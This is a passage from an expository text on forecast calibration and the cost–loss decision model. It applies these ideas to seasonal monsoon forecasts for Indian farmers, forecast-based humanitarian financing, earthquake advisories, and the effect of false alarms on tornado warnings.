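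*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the same equivalence for decisions of any kind. Forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user who takes them at face value could have done better by consistently swapping one action for another.

A user who takes a calibrated forecast at face value also does at least as well as under the best fixed policy. Always protecting and never protecting are both rules that the user could follow, and the threshold rule costs no more than either. In the earlier example of a hazard with a 2% base rate, the user with α = 0.005 lost heavily by protecting only after alarms. Had the forecaster stated 9.3% and 1.1% instead of "yes" and "no", this user would have seen that both were above 0.5% and protected every time, and V would have been 0 instead of −1.13.

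Simeone points out that this optimality holds only on average and only among rules that use nothing but the forecast. A user with other information may do better, even if that information is just another calibrated forecast. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) deals with users who receive several at once, and starts from the premise that calibration alone may not determine what they should conclude. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10% and two calibrated forecasters both say 30%. If they relied on the same evidence, the probability is 30%. If each relied on separate evidence, with errors unrelated to the other's, Bayes' rule gives about 62%. A user with α = 0.5 should protect in the second case but not in the first, although each forecaster's calibration record would look the same in both.

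### The price of miscalibration

When a forecaster is miscalibrated, the cost to a user depends on where α lies.

If f > α > π, the user protects and pays C, which is αL. Not protecting would have cost πL on average, so the user overpays by an average of (α − π)L.

If f < α < π, the user does nothing and loses πL on average. Protecting would have cost αL, which is (π − α)L less.

If α is above both f and π, or below both, the user takes the right action anyway and overpays nothing. The price of miscalibration is therefore:

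**|π − α| × L per occasion if α lies between f and π, and 0 otherwise**

The engineer with α = 0.15 who hears 20% when the true frequency is 10% loses an extra 0.05L a night on average. The table below applies the formula to the two forecasters for users who each lose £1,000 on an unprotected frosty night. Following the base-rate forecaster is the same as choosing the best fixed policy.

| α | Base-rate forecaster | Biased forecaster, at face value | Biased forecaster, corrected |
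|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | £150,000 | £110,000 | £95,000 |
| 0.30 | £200,000 | £140,000 | £140,000 |
| 0.60 | £200,000 | £230,000 | £200,000 |

The user with α = 0.15 overpays by £50 on each of the 300 nights with a 20% forecast, a total of £15,000, but still does better than with the base rate. The user with α = 0.60 protects on the 300 nights with a 70% forecast, when frost comes only half the time, and would have done better ignoring the forecasts.

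The stated probability f determines which users lose from miscalibration but not how much each of them loses, so a tiny error in f can be expensive. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) construct an extreme case. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and a forecaster who always knows whether it will happen says 74% when it will and 76% when it won't. Always saying 75% would have been calibrated, and every forecast is within one percentage point of that. But a user with α = 0.75 takes the wrong action every time, losing an average of 0.375L more per occasion than if they had always taken the right one.

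Taking a forecast at face value raises a user's expected expense only when α lies between f and π, and then by at most |f − π| × L. The average of |f − π| over all occasions is called the expected calibration error, and multiplying it by L gives an upper limit on any user's average extra expense. The biased forecaster's expected calibration error is 0.11, so no user in the example can overpay by more than £110 a night on average. The users who lose most, with an α just under 0.70, overpay by nearly £60.

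*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (Jakaite and Schetinin, 2026) uses this reasoning to put an upper limit on the cost of errors in medical prediction. The limit is the calibration error multiplied by the combined cost of a false positive and a missed case, which equals L in the cost–loss model. With 40 cases of data, and a missed case costing twice as much as a false positive, the method guarantees only that the avoidable cost per patient is below about 40% of the cost of a false positive, though the real cost may be much smaller.

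The price formula also gives the reliability term an economic meaning. For the evenly spread users in the proof about the Brier skill score, adding up |π − α| for everyone whose α lies between π and f gives ½(f − π)². The reliability term is therefore twice the average amount that such a population overpays because of miscalibration. In the frost example, the population could collect 24% (0.039/0.160) of the savings available from perfect forecasts if it knew the corrected probabilities, but it collects only 14% if it takes the biased forecasts at face value.

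### Where calibration matters, and in which direction

The user with α = 0.30 did not overpay, even though every probability the biased forecaster stated was wrong. The forecaster said 10% or 20% when the risk was below 30%, and 70% when it was above. A user only needs each forecast to be on the correct side of a single threshold, so errors that don't cross it do not affect the decision.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the same situation in medicine. A diagnostic model tuned to one threshold may give very unreliable probabilities at other values, so its output amounts to two scores, one above the threshold and one below. This is enough for a clinic whose costs and patients stay the same. But if treatment becomes cheaper or the disease becomes more common, the clinic needs to know where the new threshold lies on the model's scale, which requires calibration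 over a wider range of probabilities. Public forecasts also need this because their users have many different thresholds.

The direction of an error matters too. A wrong alarm costs the user at most C, because the worst outcome is paying for protection against something that had no chance of happening. A wrong all-clear can cost up to L − C, which is nearly L when α is small. For the engineer at High Eggborough these limits are £20,000 and £140,000. The costs can differ greatly even when the forecasts are wrong by the same factor. Suppose C is £1,000 and L is £100,000, so that α = 0.01:

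| Stated | True frequency | User's action | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | Protects | £500 |
| 0.5% | 5% | Does nothing | £4,000 |

Each forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, but the understatement costs eight times as much. Users with low cost–loss ratios can therefore lose more on each occasion from forecasters who understate risks than from those who overstate them. Frequent overstatement can still cost more in total. If the forecaster overstated the risk every day for a year, the user would overpay by £182,500, while understating it on ten days would cost £40,000. For a user with α above 0.5, C is larger than L − C, so the limits are reversed.

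None of this is a reason for a calibrated forecaster to exaggerate. Raising a calibrated probability can only leave a user's choice unchanged or switch it to one with a higher expected cost. Raeth and Ludwig note more generally that no biased forecast can be expected to produce lower costs than the unbiased one, although a bias towards the cheaper kind of mistake does less damage than a bias the other way.

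### Correcting forecasts from their track record

A biased forecaster with good resolution is easy to correct if there is a record of past forecasts and outcomes. For each probability the forecaster has stated, the user counts how often the event followed and uses that frequency instead. Richardson calls this relabelling. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an event happens only 40% of the time when half of an ensemble's runs predict it, so the forecaster should issue 40% instead of 50%. They say these biases are generally consistent over time, which makes them easy to remove.

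Relabelling changes what the numbers mean but does not add information. According to Zhu and Ebert, forecasters can in principle always correct reliability statistically, but they cannot improve resolution that way. The base-rate forecaster has nothing to correct. For the biased forecaster, relabelling removes the penalty of 0.016 but leaves resolution at 0.039.

Siegert shows that forecasts may also need little correction. He examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, made a few months ahead by an American ensemble. After he removed an average warm bias of 0.64°C, a further statistical correction improved the forecasts' error score only from 0.138 to 0.136. The choice of reference forecast mattered much more. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the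 previous summer, because European summers had been getting warmer. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best easily available alternative, since a weak alternative makes them look more useful than they are.

The record must be long enough to reveal the bias. Suppose a forecaster has said 20% on 20 occasions and the event followed twice. The true frequency might be 10%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two events or fewer about one time in five, so a user with α = 0.15 still cannot tell whether to protect. If the event followed 10 of 100 such forecasts, the chance of so few events under perfect calibration would be below 1%, and relabelling would be well supported. Forecasters who use many different probabilities need longer records, because the events must be counted separately for each probability.

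Fitting a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies reduces the data needed. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, so it works well only if the forecaster's bias has roughly that shape. Another method, isotonic regression, only requires that a higher stated probability never translates into a lower corrected one. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on the error left after isotonic regression, and give an example in which Platt scaling leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

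The bias must also stay the same, or the user must keep updating the correction. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) shows how to update it without assuming that the future resembles the past. Before each forecast, the method uses the errors so far to choose a probability that will not add to them on balance, whatever happens next. Miscalibration shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Applied to an existing forecaster, the method restores calibration and matches the forecaster's accuracy in the long run.

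Their result also shows that a good calibration record is not evidence that the forecaster understands the event, because a forecaster can achieve calibration by bookkeeping alone, even against an opponent. But the method, like every other form of relabelling, needs a record of outcomes. Without one, a user who hears 20% can't know whether to read it as 10%, 20% or 40%, and someone who can only give a range for the true frequency needs a different decision rule.

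### Decision calibration

Calibration for every possible forecast is a demanding standard, especially when there are more than two outcomes. A dermatology model that assigns probabilities to many skin diseases can produce so many combinations of probabilities that no hospital has enough patients to check each one. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker standard, decision calibration, which checks only the differences that could affect a decision.

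Their definition starts with a group of users, each with a table of losses and a rule for turning forecasts into actions. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for that group if the average loss that each rule should produce according to the forecasts equals the average loss it actually produces. This must hold when users apply one another's rules as well as their own. It gives each user two guarantees:

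- No regret: acting on the forecasts at face value costs no more, on average, than following any other rule in the group.
- Accurate loss estimation: the user knows in advance what the average loss will be.

The frost example shows why these are separate guarantees. The user with α = 0.30 has no regret, since no other rule based on the biased forecasts would cost less. But this user expects to spend £190,000 and actually spends £140,000, because the stated probabilities imply 100 frosts on the 700 nights without protection and only 50 occur. With the base-rate forecasts, the same user's expected and actual costs are both £200,000. Those forecasts pass both tests and save nothing, so a forecast can have decision calibration, or ordinary calibration, without being worth having. Zhao and colleagues consider accurate cost estimates important because users often learn the outcome late or never,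 as when a hospital loses touch with a patient.

Decision calibration for every possible user is the same as full calibration, and the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows manageably. The usual check on machine-learning classifiers covers only the probability of the most likely answer. Zhao and colleagues show that this protects users only when they must either accept the model's answer or decline to give one, and all wrong answers are equally bad. Their correction method improved decisions on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

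*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes Calibration Decision Loss, a single-number measure that Hu and Wu introduced in 2024. It is the most that any user could lose by trusting a forecaster's stated probabilities, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The formula for a single α gives the corresponding loss for one fixed decision.

This number is hard to measure. Bairaktari and colleagues imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. In hindsight, someone could match each probability to its outcome and conclude that the users should have acted differently every time. The measured loss would be at least 1/9 however many forecasts there were, though the true loss is zero. Rossellini and colleagues point out that the expected calibration error has a similar flaw.

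One of the two main ways around the problem, from Rossellini and colleagues, is to compare the user's decisions only with rules under which a higher forecast never makes the user less likely to act. They reason that nobody would carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50% but leave it at home when the chance is higher. They then check calibration over ranges of probability instead of single values, which suits a doctor who needs to know whether a patient's risk is above 80% but not whether it is 73% or 74%. The error in their measure falls with the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many forecasts.

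Bairaktari and colleagues think that limiting the alternatives in this way weakens the guarantee and makes the choice of permitted rules arbitrary. They propose instead that users round the stated probabilities before acting on them. The simplest version sorts forecasts into bins, about ten for 1,000 forecasts. Its error falls only with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many. Their new measure uses softened bins, and they prove that it still limits every user's loss and that its error falls at close to the fastest possible rate. These rates describe absolute error, and for probabilities well below 1% even a long record may contain too few events to be informative.

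### A test on weather forecasts

Raeth and Ludwig tested decision calibration by comparing ECMWF's ensemble with a machine-learning one, ArchesWeatherGen, using 50-member forecasts for 2021 up to 15 days ahead. The simulated users promised power from offshore wind farms and made separate decisions about whether to protect against frost and heat. For the frost and heat decisions, Raeth and Ludwig varied both the critical temperature and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake.

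For frost, the two models had about equal standard scores 15 days ahead. But ArchesWeatherGen cost users up to 15% less than ECMWF's ensemble when damage began only at low temperatures, and up to 11% more when it began at milder ones. For heat, the standard scores were again similar, but ArchesWeatherGen cost up to 9% less ten days ahead for users with high critical temperatures, and it did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. A simple warm or cold bias probably does not explain the frost results, because the usual checks found no such bias at the longer ranges and the differences remained when the two kinds of mistake were equally costly.

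Raeth and Ludwig measure decision calibration as the gap between the expense a user expected and the expense that followed. ArchesWeatherGen's gap was up to 19% smaller than ECMWF's for some frost decisions and up to 15% larger for others. These figures are harder to interpret than the costs, because the gap was calculated separately for each forecast before averaging. An unprotected user who is correctly told that the probability is 20% expects to lose 0.2L and then loses either nothing or L, so the gap averages 0.32L even though the forecast is perfectly calibrated. A more confident forecaster will have a smaller gap even if it is no better calibrated.

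The ECMWF ensemble and ArchesWeatherGen were scored against different records of the actual weather, ECMWF's operational analysis for the ensemble and a historical reconstruction called ERA5 for ArchesWeatherGen. Some of the difference in their scores could come from the records.

The two models were much closer on wind power. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because a wind farm operator chooses among 11 actions covering the whole range of output, with similar penalties for errors throughout, so the forecasts' value to the operator depends on their quality across that range, much as a general skill score does. A farmer protecting a crop depends on the forecasts only around one critical temperature, and a general score may reveal very little about their quality there.

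## Acting on weak forecasts of weather, climate and earthquakes

In Raeth and Ludwig's tests, simulated farmers and grid operators always took the action that the forecast and their costs implied. Real users may misread a forecast, distrust it, lack the money to act on it, or fear blame if they act and nothing happens. The best evidence on how people use weak forecasts comes from farming, disaster relief, and warnings of earthquakes and tornadoes.

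### Seasonal forecasts and Indian farmers

Seasonal forecasts estimate whether the next few months will be warmer, cooler, wetter or drier than usual, with much less skill than forecasts for the next few days. Gagnon and Verret, in *Relative Economical Value of CMC Seasonal Forecasts*, calculated V for the Canadian Meteorological Centre's seasonal forecasts by running its models on the seasons from 1969 to 1994. They sorted temperature and precipitation into "below", "near" and "above normal", each with a base rate of about a third. For temperature, V peaked at 0.25 in spring and 0.35 in summer. For precipitation it was at most about 0.09, and users with a cost–loss ratio below 0.2 or above 0.45 gained nothing from the precipitation forecasts.

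Indian farmers who depend on the summer monsoon must choose their crops, seed and fertiliser before they know how much rain will fall. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has issued monsoon forecasts since the 1880s. Rosenzweig and Udry (2014), in *Forecasting Profitability*, compared the IMD's forecasts of July–September rainfall with rain-gauge readings in six villages from 2005 to 2011. In four villages in Maharashtra the correlation was 0.27, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. In two villages in Andhra Pradesh there was no positive correlation. Across a wider sample of Indian villages from 1999 to 2006, the correlation was 0.13.

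A correlation of 0.27 between forecasts and rainfall has little value in the cost–loss model. If both follow a bell curve, rainfall will be below its median in about 59% of years with a below-median forecast and 41% of years with an above-median forecast. V is then at most 0.17 for a farmer choosing between two actions, and only farmers with a cost–loss ratio between 0.41 and 0.59 benefit from the forecasts.

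Farmers nevertheless used the forecasts. Across the six villages, they spent about 1.5% more at planting for each percentage point that the IMD added to its rainfall forecast. In Andhra Pradesh, where the forecasts had no skill, the response was less than a third of that in Maharashtra and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with the cost–loss model, in which the best response to a forecast without skill is to ignore it. In a national sample of 2,219 farmers, spending also followed the forecasts more closely where the forecasts had more skill, especially on land without irrigation.

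The estimates of local skill are rough because each covers only seven or eight seasons. With seven seasons, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction about a third of the time. But Rosenzweig and Udry rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts had no skill anywhere, and their result held up when they corrected for errors in the skill estimates. They did not investigate how farmers learn which forecasts to trust. They later calculated, in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (2019), that accurate forecasts across India would be worth tens of billions of rupees to farmers and wage workers.

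To test what farmers do with a better forecast, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into 100 that could buy a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, 100 that received nothing, and 50 that could buy insurance against a late monsoon. The forecast came from a model developed at the Potsdam Institute in Germany, and farmers received it in May 2022, several weeks before the rains. Enumerators told them that it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten.

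This is a strong record for a seasonal forecast. Onset dates in Telangana have a standard deviation of about 20 days, so predicting the average date every year would be right to within a week only about a quarter of the time, assuming a bell curve. But much of the record is a reconstruction, because researchers published the method in 2016 and applied it to earlier years. The climate scientist Roxy Mathew Koll told the news agency IPS that the Potsdam forecasts have "limited application" because they do not come from a full dynamic model like the IMD's. When Burlig and colleagues wrote, the method covered only three regions of India.

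Before issuing the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over the possible onset periods to show when they expected the rain. The forecast was for an average monsoon. An early monsoon means a longer season and better yields, so this was bad news for farmers who expected an early one and good news for those who expected a late one. The table compares farmers offered the forecast with control farmers who had similar expectations.

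| What the farmer expected | Land cultivated | Spending on inputs | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −22% | about −10% | −$400 |
| Average monsoon | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Late monsoon | +21% | +31% | −$65 |

Farmers changed their plans in the direction the forecast implied, but their profits did not clearly improve. The estimates of the change in spending by farmers expecting an early monsoon and of the $65 fall in profit are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Burlig and colleagues attribute part of the disappointing profit to floods in July, which the forecast did not cover. The floods destroyed more crops among farmers who had expected a late monsoon, probably because the forecast had led them to plant more valuable crops. The clearest benefit was a 7% rise in food consumption per person across all the farmers offered the forecast.

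The experiment covered one season, and the forecast was right, so it gives no direct evidence about the roughly one year in four when the forecast is off by more than a week. In such a year, a farmer who had planted a fifth more land could have lost more than a neighbour without a forecast.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would begin. The forecasts gave the probability that the rains would start in each of the next four weeks. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, who built the forecasts, describe their method in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026). They left the planting decision to farmers because a household with irrigation or a second income can take risks that other households cannot.

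Aitken and colleagues also compared the forecasts with what a farmer would already know. The usual reference is the historical distribution of onset dates, but a farmer on 26 June may also know that the monsoon has not yet come. In one region, the historical distribution gives a 9% chance of onset in the following week. Ruling out the dates that have already passed raises that chance to 42%. They call this updated distribution the "evolving-expectations" model and argue that nobody should send out a forecast that cannot beat it.

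The machine-learning weather models did not reliably beat the updated distribution more than a week ahead, so the team combined two of them with it. From 2000 to 2024, the combined forecasts had Brier scores 5–10% better than the historical distribution over all four weeks. One week ahead, they were about 25% better than the historical distribution but only about 15% better than the updated one, so comparing them only with the historical distribution would have overstated what farmers gained. The combined forecasts were well calibrated, whereas the raw probabilities from one of the weather models were overconfident. The improvement was smaller in tests on 1965–1978.

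The 2025 monsoon reached the Indian mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The combined forecasts were about as accurate as in a normal year, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of the historical distribution, which did badly. But in 7 of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had begun before the first message went out.

Aitken and colleagues do not report what the 38 million farmers did or earned. They argue that one season's profits could not show whether a forecast was useful, because a cautious farmer might sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield. They recommend checking whether farmers change their decisions. This test works only if farmers understand the forecast, since those who misread it will change their decisions too.

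### Drought forecasts taken as certain

During the El Niño of 1997–98, many people in southern Africa, including farmers, mistook a forecast of a higher chance of below-normal rainfall for a definite prediction of drought. El Niño is a periodic warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to the region, but this time the drought did not come. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), citing a 2000 study by Dilley, reports that farmers had planted less land and that the public reacted angrily.

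One season without drought does not show that the forecast was wrong. But planting less land was an expensive response to a raised probability of drought, because farmers would lose part of a normal harvest if the rains came and could not replant once the season had passed. Such a measure has a high cost–loss ratio, so only a high probability justifies it. Sowing part of the land with a drought-resistant crop would have been justified at a lower probability.

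A forecast can also lead farmers to spend too much. Rosenzweig and Udry cite a 2012 press report about Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, a farmer in Maharashtra who spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser after the IMD repeated its forecast of a normal monsoon. Rainfall at the time of the report was 22% below normal.

### Triggers for humanitarian action

Relief agencies have more often failed by waiting. Famine warnings for southern Somalia began 11 months before the famine of 2011, and a warning three months ahead predicted famine itself. According to Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, donors had provided only 47% of the money requested for Somalia during months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the official declaration of famine, they had given more than the original request. Over the previous 20 years, only about 12% of disaster funding had gone to reducing risk beforehand. The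 paper's explanations include long arguments over what to do, donors' reluctance to pay for something that might not happen, and officials' fear of blame for a false alarm.

Forecast-based financing deals with these problems by settling the decision in advance. An agency and its donors agree which action to take, which forecast probability will trigger it, and who will carry it out. When a forecast reaches the trigger, the money is released automatically.

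Planners begin by discarding any action that they could not finish between the forecast and the disaster. For each remaining action, they go through past forecasts and count how often the disaster followed when the probability was at or above a possible trigger p:

**Correct alarm ratio at p = hits / (hits + false alarms)**

One minus this ratio is the false alarm ratio, which relief workers call the rate of acting "in vain". Raising p usually lowers this rate, but it also leads to action before fewer disasters. Planners pick a trigger that keeps the rate within the limit they agreed for that action.

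A forecast can be too unreliable for its users to act on. In a British trial of warnings for surface flooding, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, a correct alarm ratio of 25%. Emergency responders had said that below 70% they could do little more than raise awareness.

The Uganda Red Cross applied the method in the flood-prone Teso region, as Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) describe in *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*. At workshops, disaster managers considered the costs of acting successfully, failing to act before a flood, and acting in vain. They then said how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain for each action. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept even one unnecessary evacuation. For three cheaper actions, they agreed to accept acting in vain about half the time.

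| Action | Time needed | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Handing out water containers, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Digging drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Moving food to storage on high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

The 50% limit implies a higher cost–loss ratio than in the commercial examples, where protection was often worthwhile at probabilities of a few percent. In the cost–loss model, a user should lower the trigger until disasters follow the weakest alarms with frequency α. If disasters follow half of all alarms, they follow fewer than half of the weakest ones, so the managers' implied α is somewhat below 0.5. Chlorine and trenches seem cheap compared with an outbreak of waterborne disease, so the limit probably reflects other costs. A charity that often acts in vain may lose donors, and money spent on one village is not available for the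 next.

How long an action helps also affects the count of hits and false alarms. If the managers dig trenches and a flood arrives five days after the forecast date, a forecaster would record a false alarm for that date, but the trenches still work. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore count a flood at any time during the action's useful life as a hit, and do not trigger the same action again until that period ends. This suits forecasts that are poor at timing, but it also makes any forecast look better, because a flood is much more likely within 90 days of a randomly chosen date than on the date itself. A fair test would compare acting on the forecast with digging trenches at the start of every rainy season.

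The Ugandan planners had little data to test their triggers. The region had one river gauge with records, and the global flood model they used had not been adjusted to local rivers. They had forecasts for 2009 to 2014, but humanitarian records for one project area showed floods in only three of those years. If a trigger had been reached four times and floods had followed twice, the observed rate of acting in vain would be 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 90%. The researchers therefore also estimated the chance that a trigger's true rate would exceed the managers' limit. Andrea Ficchì of the University of Reading reports that later work for the Uganda Red Cross used 21 years of reconstructed forecasts to choose the lead times, trigger probabilities and locations.

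A forecast first triggered action in Uganda in November 2015, and people in the region later reported flooding. The Red Cross had already acted on a seasonal forecast in 2008, when its West Africa regional office bought relief supplies early after forecasters predicted above-normal rain. When floods came, supplies were available in about 2 days instead of about 40. In May 2018 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies opened its emergency fund to forecast-based action, which the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre describes as a first for humanitarian financing.

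The UN tried the approach in Bangladesh in July 2020, when a flood forecast released money for the World Food Programme to pay households before the water peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared the recipients with similar households that had received nothing. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. As in Telangana, the forecast was right, so the comparison measures the benefit of acting on a correct forecast. The policy's net benefit also depends on how often the agency pays out and no flood follows, although poor households can still use the cash.

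### Large increases in small probabilities

Earthquake forecasters can sometimes say that the danger has risen a hundredfold, but they can rarely say that an earthquake is likely. Small earthquakes tend to cluster, and a cluster makes a large one more probable for a few days or weeks, though most clusters die away without one.

From early 2009, a series of small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, combined short-term earthquake probabilities with estimates of casualties and evacuation costs. The probability of a damaging earthquake had risen many times over but was still below the threshold at which evacuating would have been worth the cost.

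As an illustration with invented round numbers, suppose evacuation costs €100 per resident per day, a strong earthquake would kill 1 in 200 of those who stayed, and the authorities will spend €2 million to prevent one death. The preventable loss is then €10,000 per resident, and α is 0.01. If the small earthquakes raise the daily probability of a strong one from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, evacuation still costs ten times the loss it is expected to prevent. But for people in the weakest buildings, where a strong earthquake might kill 1 in 10, α is only 0.0005, so evacuation is worthwhile at the same forecast probability.

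A decision about whether to evacuate has to be judged by the probability and costs at the time. The deaths at L'Aquila therefore do not by themselves show that the authorities should have evacuated the city. In the Netherlands in 1995, the authorities moved about 200,000 people away from rivers in flood and the dykes held, but that does not show that the evacuation was a mistake.

Japan responds to small probabilities with cheaper measures. On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory about a possible giant earthquake in the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone along the country's southern coast. The agency put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake in the following week at about 1 in several hundred, compared with about 1 in 1,000 in a normal week. It based the estimate on a worldwide count of 1,437 earthquakes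 of magnitude 7 or more between 1904 and 2014, six of which were followed within seven days by an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area.

The government asked people to continue their daily lives but check their emergency supplies and evacuation routes. No giant earthquake followed, and the advisory ended after a week. In December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off northern Japan, the agency issued a similar advisory for that coast, with a probability of about 1 in 100. That week also passed without a larger earthquake.

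If these probabilities are right, about 99 out of 100 such advisories will be false alarms. Checking a torch and a water supply takes an hour, so it can be worthwhile even when the probability is 1% or much lower. But the August 2024 advisory also led railways to slow some trains, and hotels lost bookings in the middle of the summer holidays.

### False alarms and trust

In the cost–loss model, people respond to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. If they do not, a false alarm wastes protection and also makes later alarms less useful. Roulston and Smith extend the model by letting the share of people who respond fall as false alarms become more common. The best threshold for issuing a warning is then higher than the cost–loss ratio, C/L.

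The earlier example of the hazard with a 2% base rate shows why. Over 1,000 occasions, an event followed 6 of the forecaster's 20 strong alarms and 4 of the 88 weak ones. Consider users with an α of 0.02, who pay £2,000 to protect against a loss of £100,000. The table compares two policies for issuing warnings. In the last column, people respond to 90% of warnings if they receive only the strong ones, and 60% if they receive them all.

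| Policy | False alarm ratio | Saving if everyone responds | Saving with partial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue all alarms | 91% | £784,000 | £470,400 |
| Issue only strong alarms | 70% | £560,000 | £504,000 |

Issuing every alarm is better than issuing only the strong ones if everyone responds, but worse if the extra false alarms reduce the response to less than about 71% of the response to the strong ones. Forecasters therefore need to know how much false alarms weaken the response.

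Around three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher, after allowing for other differences. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by issuing either more or fewer warnings. More warnings would catch more tornadoes, but the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit.

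Surveys give a less consistent picture. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action. But people's estimates of the local ratio were unrelated to the true one, and they disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. If residents do not know how often warnings fail, it is unclear how false alarms would discourage them, and some other difference between the counties might explain the result. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and did not find that false alarms reduced protective behaviour. They concluded that worries about a complacent public may be exaggerated.

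The casualty study is stronger evidence about harm because it counts deaths and injuries, while the surveys rely on what people say they did or would do. But it has no data on whether anyone ignored a warning. Together, the studies support a moderate cry-wolf effect for tornadoes, though its size is uncertain.

Loss of trust after repeated false alarms could change which forecast is best for a city. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares ECMWF's physics-based and machine-learning models, with a penalty for this loss. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model caught more events and was better when protection was cheap, while the machine-learning model gave fewer false alarms and was better when protection cost more. The rankings depended heavily on the assumed penalties, so they don't show how quickly people lose trust.

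### What the successful cases share

Forecasters could try to improve on a known base rate, and users could rely on it when they had nothing better. In Japan, the forecast came almost entirely from the base rate, a worldwide count of how often a larger earthquake followed one of magnitude 7. For the Indian monsoon, the designers of the 2025 forecasts used a century of rainfall records to check that they were adding to what farmers already knew.

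A track record let users decide how much weight to give a forecast. The farmers in Telangana heard how often the forecast had been right, and it moved their expectations only part of the way towards the forecast date. The IMD's forecasts were much weaker, but farmers could compare them with the rain that fell each year, and seem to have relied on them only where the forecasts worked. A long record is less useful if users cannot tell from it how well forecasts have done in their own area, which may be why people's beliefs about tornado warnings were so inaccurate.

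The actions that suited weak forecasts were cheap and either reversible or useful later. Relief supplies bought too early in West Africa would have kept until another flood. By contrast, farmers who leave land unplanted lose that season's crop, and an unnecessary evacuation can waste money and damage an official's reputation. Reversible actions limit the damage from a wrong forecast, which matters most when the forecast's record is too short to trust.

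Agreeing on a trigger in advance mattered most where one organisation acted on behalf of others. Farmers could each choose their own threshold, but a relief agency had to satisfy donors and officials who might blame it for acting in vain. In Uganda, the managers had agreed on an acceptable rate of false alarms before any forecast arrived, so a single false alarm would not have shown that anyone had made a mistake. Somalia had no such agreement, and the money was not released despite 11 months of warnings.

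## Single decisions, extreme losses and precaution

A relief agency that keeps the same trigger for decades can check whether its savings outweigh the cost of its false alarms, but some decisions come only once. In June 1944 General Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings because of the weather forecast, then launched them a day later. *D Minus Months* treats the episode as the archetype of a weather-sensitive decision. Eisenhower could not average his losses over many invasions, so the road engineer's reason for acting when the probability reaches C/L, that it gives the lowest average cost, did not apply to him.

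### Why the rule can apply to a decision taken once

One answer is that nobody makes only one decision. A government faces many unrelated choices, and if it picks the option with the lower expected cost each time, its total cost will probably be lower than under another policy. This argument works when the stakes are of similar size and the outcomes are mostly independent. It fails when a single loss is large enough to outweigh the rest or prevent any further decisions.

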